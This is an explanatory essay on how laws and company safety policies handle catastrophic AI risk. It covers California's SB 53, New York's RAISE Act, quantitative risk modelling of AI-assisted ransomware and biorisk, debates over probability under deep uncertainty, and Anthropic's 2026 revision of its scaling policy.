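New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The New York act now relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

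"Unreasonable" has a longer legal history than "sufficiently" or "acceptable". American courts deciding negligence cases often weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, leaving out a $10 million safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion disaster is unreasonable if the chance of the disaster exceeds 1%. If the safeguard costs only $100,000, the cut-off falls to 1 in 10,000. The cut-off depends on how much it would have cost a company to make its model safer, which is a principled reason not to translate "unreasonable" into one probability. The disadvantage is that nobody knows the cut-off until a court has examined the costs.

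NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It treats risk as a combination of probability and consequence but doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, on the grounds that tolerance depends on the context and the use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, NIST asks organisations to specify why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. Leaving the tolerance to each organisation makes sense for guidance that has to serve both hospitals and film studios, but it is less convincing for a biological attack, which would mostly harm people outside the organisation that set the tolerance.

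| Text | Numbers | Where a probability could go |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None for thresholds | "Intolerable" risk |
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ operations | "Acceptable" risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more than 50 people or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 people or $1 billion | "Unreasonable" risk |
| NIST framework | None | The user's own tolerance |

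The computing-power thresholds that decide which models the rules cover quickly become outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its strictest duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. Governments have good reason to fear writing a number into law that will soon be wrong. But the chairs could identify this problem because the threshold was a number they could compare with forecasts of new models.

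### Does a fine for broken promises reward vague ones?

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

A company that promises a numerical limit gives the public more information than one that makes a vague promise, but it also takes on more legal risk. Suppose two companies have identical models. One has promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and the other has promised to keep it "acceptably low". If a new study convinces everyone that the chance is 1 in 2,000, the Attorney General can show that the first company's risk is five times its limit. To win against the second company, the state would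 have to persuade a court that 1 in 2,000 is not acceptably low.

Under SB 53's wording, a company would be safer publishing a risk estimate than committing to a limit. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. A company that honestly but wrongly estimated its risk at 1 in 20,000 would therefore have a defence, but it might not have one if it promised to stay below 1 in 10,000 and missed despite an honest effort. A court could still reduce the penalty for missing the limit, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

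The fine is probably too small to explain much of the companies' vagueness. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could cost more than the penalty, although that concern is part of a wider fear of putting risk estimates in writing. Anthropic replaced fixed thresholds with broader descriptions in 2024, and OpenAI adopted its current wording in April 2025, both before SB 53 became law. The penalty therefore did not cause the vagueness, though it may discourage companies from becoming more precise.

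A regulator could counter the incentive by rejecting frameworks that are too vague. SB 53 also penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the Attorney General might argue that a framework with no usable thresholds doesn't comply. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because a company only has to describe how it "approaches" thresholds. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement it, still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faced.

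Companies can also change their promises. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so for up to a month outsiders could be judging the company by a document it no longer uses. The law sets no minimum standard for the justification and doesn't forbid a company from weakening a threshold it is about to cross.

Compliance is even harder to check. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law dropped them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be more useful than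 this suggests, because SB 53 protects employees who assess and manage these risks, and they would know if their employer had skipped a test. They would find it harder to prove that their employer had accepted more than a "material" risk.

The case for California's approach is that regulators know less than the companies do. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. The lack of evidence is a good reason to let companies experiment with different tests, but a weaker reason to let them leave out their risk tolerance, since a regulator would need that, among other things, to compare their experiments.

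A federal law would involve the same choices. Suppose Congress let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. "Imminent" is another term of degree, and it would be hard to apply to a danger that might take months to develop after a model's release.

### When is it worth being precise in advance?

Lawyers have long argued over whether laws should be precise rules, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour", or open standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated this as a question of when to decide what a law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule decide most of this before anyone acts, while those who write a standard leave it to courts to decide afterwards, case by case.

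Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose a precise rule costs $20 million to research and draft, and then $100,000 each time somebody applies it. A standard costs $1 million to draft and $2 million to apply, because each case needs its own investigation. These figures are invented, but they show how the comparison works. The rule costs an extra $19 million at the start and saves $1.9 million per case, so the two cost the same after

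19 ÷ 1.9 = 10 cases.

If there will be hundreds of similar cases, the rule takes much less work overall. If there will be only two or three, or if each is so different that it would need its own rule, lawmakers do better to wait. Kaplow also counted the burden on people who have to obey the law. Drivers can read a speed limit off a sign, but to follow a standard they must guess what a court will later call reasonable, and some will guess wrong or not bother to find out.

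AI catastrophes seem clearly better suited to a general standard than to detailed rules. They would be rare and varied, since a released pathogen has little in common with an attack on a power grid, so nobody could write a detailed rule for each one in advance.

But a standard only works if the later judgement comes in time to influence behaviour. After an attack that killed 100,000 people, a court could find that a company had taken an unreasonable risk, but the company could not pay for the damage, and a $1 million penalty would be negligible by comparison. The law needs to influence the earlier decision to release a model or keep training it. Companies make that decision often. If twelve companies each released four models a year, they would make 48 such decisions, enough to pass the ten-case mark in under three months.

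Companies test most new models for the same few dangers, which is a reason to have common rules about what to test and when to report. But the models, their safeguards and the tools connected to them change every time, so it also helps to leave room for judgement about the results.

Lawmakers could decide once what yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is tolerable, because the answer need not depend on which company built the model. But someone would have to work out for each model whether it stays below that limit. A numerical limit would therefore offer only part of the saving that Kaplow expected from rules. It would end arguments about what "material" means, but every release would still need an expensive risk estimate. Police can easily enforce a speed limit because they have radar guns, but AI regulators have no comparable tool for measuring the probability of a catastrophe.

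A single risk limit for all models is also open to the serious objection that it ignores their different benefits. A model that speeds up vaccine research might justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. Lawmakers could respond by setting a ceiling that no benefit can justify exceeding, and weighing risks below it against benefits case by case.

Under SB 53 and the EU code, each company mostly defines the threshold for its own models, before any incident occurs. Leaving this to companies rather than to a legislature or court uses their expertise and saves public money, but it produces a different rule for each company, and each company profits if its own rule is lenient.

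### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Schuett and colleagues also asked experts who should set thresholds for advanced AI, using the same scale from −2 to 2. The experts disliked leaving that decision to companies.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
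| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

On average, the experts agreed less with companies setting their own thresholds than with any of the other 97 statements. They worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). Yet California and the EU largely adopted this arrangement in 2025, with public officials supervising it. The survey ran in autumn 2024, before either text was final, so the experts were not judging those schemes. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and fewer than 130 answered this question. About a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private business, so the results do not simply reflect what companies or the general public want.

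The experts were also cautious about numbers, agreeing only moderately that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative (0.62). Their average score was exactly zero on whether a company should automatically have to withhold a model that exceeds a risk threshold. The researchers attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. The experts were much more willing to let risk thresholds inform deployment decisions (1.22).

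The argument against letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable applies even if they are careful and honest. Suppose a company's best scientists correctly estimate that a model carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Their expertise can't settle whether the risk is worth taking, because that depends on how people value the model's benefits, how they feel about rare disasters compared with everyday dangers, and whether it is fair to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. Most potential victims would have no shares in the company and no vote on its board. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set numerical limits on the public's behalf.

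People can judge whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is too high without understanding how a model works, though they need someone they trust to tell them whether 1 in 1,000 is the right estimate. Some of the survey's participants warned that people without technical knowledge might have little to contribute, and support for public input (0.66) was weaker than for input from academics (1.43) or AI companies (1.12). The experts were neutral on whether to derive risk thresholds from the risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02).

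Letting companies define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk has some legitimacy, because California's elected lawmakers knew companies would do so and voters can replace lawmakers who delegate too much. But voters cannot easily object to a level of risk that neither the legislature nor the company has stated. Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk themselves and let companies choose the tests and safeguards, which would keep most of the flexibility that companies ask for. Legislators would then need a credible way to estimate whether a model stayed within the limit.

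## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to set a limit?

The AI industry's main argument against numerical risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to tell whether a model exceeds one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk limits work in aviation, where regulators have accident data and engineers understand how aircraft fail. It argues that frontier AI is different because there is no comparable historical record, AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and the interactions between technology and society are hard to model. People who want to cause harm also adapt to the defences they meet, a difficulty the Forum doesn't mention.

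### Four obstacles to an estimate

No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe of the size that safety policies cover, so there is no past rate to project forward. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly risk were as high as 26%, there would be a 5% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without one.

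Aircraft engineers can partly get around this problem by counting how often parts such as pumps and sensors fail, then calculating how often a combination of failures would bring down an aircraft. They can do this even for a design that has never crashed. AI developers have no list of parts with known failure rates, and a new model may have abilities that nobody planned.

Criminals, unlike metal fatigue, respond to the precautions taken against them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both stealing its victims' data and encrypting their files, which now increasingly just steals the data. Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

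The harm then depends on how other people respond. A ransomware gang earns less if its victims keep good backups or refuse on principle to pay. An epidemic's death toll would depend on how quickly health agencies noticed it and whether the public followed their advice.

All four obstacles are real, but they rule out a numerical limit only if the limit needs a precise estimate. How accurate an estimate has to be depends on how close it is to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and estimates could be ten times too high or too low. A model with a best estimate of 1 in 100 would exceed the limit even if its true risk were 1 in 1,000. If the best estimate were 1 in 20,000, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, so nobody could tell whether the model met the limit.

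Capability thresholds, which the Forum prefers for now, still involve some estimation. Deciding that an ability is dangerous enough to require safeguards means judging how likely it is to lead to harm.

The Forum also wants many parties to discuss the trade-offs between values that a risk limit involves. Better estimates would not settle those.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI has tried to produce estimates despite these obstacles. In December 2025 it published a general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), alongside the report on cyberattacks, which applies the method to nine scenarios.

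Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to theft of secrets by government hackers. In one, gangs of about ten people use flaws in internet-facing software to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, then steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

The researchers split the yearly harm from each scenario into four factors:

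number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

They break the chance of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. A ransomware gang has to get into the network, run its own code, gain administrator rights, find the valuable files and so on. Failure at any stage stops the attack, so the researchers multiply together the chances of success at each stage.

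They first use police reports, industry surveys and past cases to estimate every factor for a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. Their estimate of the number of gangs shows how much judgement this takes. They began with about 700 ransomware "affiliates", groups and individuals who carry out attacks using software rented from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, and that 40% of the 200 attacked companies of the right size, which left 80. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws, which left about ten gangs.

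To account for AI, the researchers use two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or fix. No data connects scores on either benchmark to the success of real crimes, so the researchers ask experts to suppose that a given puzzle is the hardest task an AI model can solve, then estimate how many gangs there would be and how often each stage of an attack would succeed. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, a procedure adapted from the Delphi method of surveying experts in rounds.

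Finally, a computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, using different experts' ranges. The result is a spread of possible losses, with more likely losses appearing more often.

The weakest part of the estimate is the step from benchmark scores to actual crimes. SaferAI had no test of how well an AI model negotiates a ransom, so it used scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, partly because some of the puzzles involve cryptography. Many of the experts found it hard to generalise from these puzzles to negotiating with a victim.

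The method also takes a lot of experts' time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each of them, and the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, where both panels gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI multiplied the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

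The best AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The researchers think the reductions occurred partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original experts, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a later study of AI-simulated expert panels, describes quantitative modelling of AI risk as still emerging and counts cyberattacks among its most developed areas.

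### How a Bayesian network combines evidence

SaferAI connects its estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link uncertain quantities and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. Arrows run from the benchmark score to the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage and the damage, so changing the score updates every estimate that depends on it.

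A small invented example shows how this works. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can write working attack code. They expect 20% of attacks to succeed if it can and 5% if it can't. The overall chance of success is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

The model then passes a test of whether it can write attack code, which 90% of capable models and 20% of the others pass. The probability that it has this ability rises from 30% to about 66%, and the chance that an attack succeeds rises to about 15%.

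*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to set quantitative thresholds, with phishing as an example. Quantitative thresholds would let people tell when they are getting close to one. The networks would also combine different kinds of evidence and update the result as more arrives.

A network's estimate can be wrong if its designers leave out a connection. SaferAI's network has no link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier crimes would probably attract more criminals. If AI doubled the success rate and the number of gangs doubled as a result, the risk would rise fourfold, but the network would show only a doubling. Other simplifications push the estimate up, because SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities and that defenders don't improve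 their own methods in response. To judge its safeguards with such a network, a company would have to add the chance that the safeguards fail.

### How far apart do the results lie?

For the ransomware scenario without AI, SaferAI gives low, most likely and high values for every factor. The researchers are 90% confident that the true value lies between the low and high ones. Multiplying all the low values together gives a very different result from multiplying all the high ones.

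| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.11% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per success | $350,000 | $800,000 | $1.9 million |
| Total damage per year | $29,000 | $102 million | $16 billion |

The highest total is more than 500,000 times the lowest, though no single factor looks absurdly uncertain. The chance of success varies the most because it is itself the product of nine uncertain probabilities, one for each stage.

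The range of $29,000 to $16 billion is unrealistically wide, since the factors are very unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest values at once. The simulation allows for this by mixing high and low values. For the same crime with the AI of late 2025, Murray and colleagues report a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, based on the simulated experts, so the upper end is still about 200 times the lower end.

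Suppose a regulator had set a limit of $500 million a year for this type of crime. The most likely figure in the simulation, about $103 million, is well below the limit, but the top of the range is three and a half times the limit. A company could use this analysis to argue for releasing its model, and a cautious regulator could use it to refuse. Both would agree that the risk was below a limit of $5 billion and above a limit of $5 million. A rule could reduce this disagreement by specifying which part of the range has to be below the limit.

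More research could narrow the range, but no single study would be enough, because all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in SaferAI's simulations. Some of that uncertainty comes from poor records. The researchers estimated the number of attempts per gang in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settled on 200. They also found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. That would mean about 160,000 attempts a year for each of the roughly 3,000 people they believed were involved in ransomware, so the figure must include something much broader, perhaps every phishing email.

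Ransomware is a common crime with thousands of recorded victims. Estimates for an attack that has never happened have much less behind them.

### What do experts expect from AI-enabled epidemics?

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which it called the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if AI models reached certain levels of ability, and if various safeguards were in place.

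The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% without the new abilities and at 1.5% if AI models had several of them, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Leading models now far outscore expert virologists on that kind of test, so at least part of the condition has been met.

Given these answers, the choice between limiting absolute risk and limiting marginal risk matters a great deal. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the 0.3% baseline alone would be 30 times the limit, so no AI company could meet an absolute limit, however careful it was. The increase due to AI, 1.2 percentage points, would be 120 times the limit. But the experts estimated the effect of AI in general, so their figures don't show how much of the increase any one company would be responsible for.

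A group called Active Site later ran a randomised trial to see whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and forecasters to predict the results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most of the experts and forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of an outbreak in 2028. Their estimates fell within a much narrower range once they had also seen one another's forecasts.

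The participants also predicted that an outbreak would become twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times better at the laboratory work. So they evidently thought other obstacles would remain, such as obtaining materials or avoiding the police. Nobody has tested how laboratory skill affects the chance of an outbreak, and nobody could do so safely. Still, the trial provides a kind of evidence that was scarce in 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the field and found the existing studies early-stage and often speculative.

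### Does an unprecedented event have a probability?

Some economists would object to these figures no matter how many experts supplied them. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer can calculate the chance that a house will burn down from the records of thousands of similar houses. A business owner deciding whether to launch a new kind of product has no similar cases to count.

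John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, developed this view in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people often attach probabilities to events when they don't know enough for the numbers to mean anything, which gives them false confidence. They recommend that decision-makers instead work out what is going on and choose plans that would work in many possible futures. On this view, 1.5% describes how worried the experts are, and multiplying it by a death toll doesn't produce a measurement of the risk.

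The opposing tradition, dating to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, treats probability as a degree of belief that people reveal through their choices. Suppose a company believes that releasing a model will bring $10 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the company cares only about the expected result, it should release the model only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. By releasing it, the company acts as though the chance is lower than that, even if nobody there has written down a number.

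*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to safety policies. It links how capable a model is, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk the developer tolerates. Any two of these determine the third, so a company's rules about safeguards imply a risk tolerance even if the company doesn't state one.

But choices don't always reveal a single probability. Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with a thought experiment about two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. Preferring it when red wins suggests they think the second urn gives less than a 50% chance of red, and preferring it when black wins suggests they think the same about black. The two chances must add up to 100%, so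 no single probability explains both choices. These people may dislike betting on odds they don't know, which is reasonable.

Imprecise probabilities offer a middle position, in which a person states a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. The gap between them shows how much the person doesn't know. Peter Walley set out the theory in terms of bets in 1991. Someone whose probability for an event runs from 10% to 40% would pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and sell one for $40 or more. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell.

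A company could use the same approach with a risk limit. If it estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500, and the limit were 1 in 10,000, it couldn't tell whether the model passed. It would need either better evidence or a rule for such cases. A wide range can be an honest way to show uncertainty, but a range from 0% to 100% is useless, and someone still has to choose where each range begins and ends. Murray and colleagues considered methods of this kind for their risk models but chose Bayesian networks, partly because imprecise probabilities can require very demanding calculations.

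A decision can at most rule out some probabilities, so the claim that every decision implies a probability goes too far. Kay and King's position is also weaker for some AI dangers than for others. An AI-assisted biological attack would be new, but laboratories can measure how often novices complete the steps, and there are records of people who have tried to make biological weapons. If developers lost control of an AI system more capable than any person, that would involve far more steps that nobody has observed.

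### Checking estimates of very rare events

Even if it makes sense to assign a probability to a rare catastrophe, outcomes provide little evidence of whether an estimate is right. One expert might put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. The chance of 50 years without a catastrophe would be 95.1% under the first estimate and 99.5% under the second, so 50 such years would give neither expert much reason to reconsider. It would take about 3,300 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the higher estimate, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

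The lack of outcomes to check estimates against is a much more serious problem than the wide range of the estimates. If a forecaster gives poor odds on rain, people will notice within months, and the forecaster can learn from the mistakes. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe gets no such correction, and a company that chooses a conveniently low figure may never face evidence against it.

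People can roughly check estimates for ransomware. SaferAI's figures implied that the gangs in its scenario collected about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to all ransomware attackers, assuming they all earned about the same, gave about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, had counted $813 million in ransoms for 2024. No comparable total exists for AI-enabled epidemics.

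For rarer events, researchers can check some parts of an estimate. The Active Site trial tested predictions about laboratory skill. SaferAI ran a simpler check by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one person in a field he knew well, but it suggests that informed reviewers can catch some bad numbers without waiting for a disaster.

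Checking each part of a risk model doesn't show which paths to catastrophe the model leaves out. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for unmodelled causes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity and said that it had not covered every possible path. For catastrophic risks, the missing paths could add more risk than the ones in the model. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it overlooks a path with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. That possibility adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the yearly risk, which is ten times the original estimate.

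For this reason, it is easier to show that a risk is too high than that it is very low. One well-supported route to disaster is enough to show that a model exceeds a limit, but to show that the model is below it, a company has to account for every route. Current methods might be good enough to apply a limit of 1 in 100 a year to some dangers, but no existing method can provide the confidence that nothing has been missed, which a limit of 1 in a million would require.

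### Should companies publish a guess?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that sound risk management requires companies to put a number on their uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to revise it as they learn more. They say a company that understands a risk poorly should still give a number, but its assessment should show a lot of uncertainty. They wrote this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, though the essay gives only their own views.

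They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found no process in any of them for producing probabilities. They want companies to estimate how likely they are to overlook a dangerous ability, to fail to detect one, or to lack adequate safeguards, and how much risk would then remain. The figures may change often, so they don't insist that the framework itself contain them. If the first three chances were 5%, 5% and 10%, and they were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 19%. That would be useful to know before relying on the safeguards, although it is not the chance of a catastrophe.

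Collman and his co-authors give the example of Anthropic, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. They argue that good evidence that the risk was below some percentage would have justified the omission, but that a lack of understanding does not. They have a point, because a company that can't estimate a risk can't know that it is small. The missing data that the Forum cites is likewise a reason to distrust low estimates as much as high ones.

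The authors also predict that honest figures would show the companies' work to be reckless, and think companies avoid publishing estimates partly for that reason. Readers can accept the case for publishing without sharing that prediction. If a company gave a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 and listed its assumptions, critics could dispute each assumption. Kay and King's worry about false confidence would still apply if the company published only a midpoint, or if journalists repeated a single number without the range.

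A published guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't oblige a company to do anything, so the people who make it risk little by giving a high number. If the company had to keep that probability below a limit, a high estimate could stop a release worth billions of dollars.

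## Does a binding limit distort the judgement of those it binds?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, said he had felt this kind of pressure inside the company. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. People generally understood the highest thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without stopping or nearly stopping AI development, perhaps for years.

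Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have badly damaged Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. He described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, so his account is evidence that the pressure existed but not that it led to a wrong finding. He was also defending a change he had championed for a year, but few employees volunteer that their employer had a motive to play down danger, which makes his account more believable.

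### Committing to the wrong thing

Karnofsky also worried that a firm commitment could turn out to be a mistake. To meet its 2025 security standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One measure limited how fast data could leave the company's network. Karnofsky thought this focus was a reasonable bet, but feared it had taken effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He also expected staff who found a rule unreasonable to follow its exact wording and forget its purpose.

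Karnofsky thought commitments worked well when the target was ambitious but achievable. The old policy required Anthropic to make it hard for users to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says this requirement led it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Many teams had to cooperate on this, and he believed they would not have managed it without a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

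The new policy drops the general promise to pause and adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to become at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a company can follow through on a non-binding goal, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

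### Does restraint help if rivals carry on?

In its announcement, Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

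In the policy, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

A hypothetical example shows when this argument holds. Five companies have equal numbers of users. The most careful one adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and each of the others adds 2 in 10,000, for a total of 9 in 10,000. If the careful company withdraws its models and its users give up AI, the total falls to 8 in 10,000. If its users move equally to the four rivals instead, and risk rises in proportion to use, each rival adds 2.5 in 10,000 and the total rises to 10 in 10,000, so the pause has made a catastrophe slightly more likely. But if the pause also persuades a government to make the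 rivals halve their risk, the total falls to 5 in 10,000.

The argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker can switch to another company's model. It is weaker for the risk that a company loses control of its own AI system. If a company stops building such a system, the total risk falls unless rivals speed up in response.

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Conditional promises are a sensible answer to a collective action problem, but Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. A shared numerical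 limit could help, because companies could compare one another's published estimates with it more easily than they could agree on whether a rival's argument was "strong".

### What people had understood Anthropic to promise

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They feared that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

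Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind, but they had already doubted that it would ever do so. It could keep the promise and use an escape clause. In the policy's first version, this clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version it applied whenever a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Using the clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which Williams and Freund preferred, was to drop the promise and explain why.

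Others had taken the promise more seriously. In April 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to his mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. He also said that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, which he called poor judgement.

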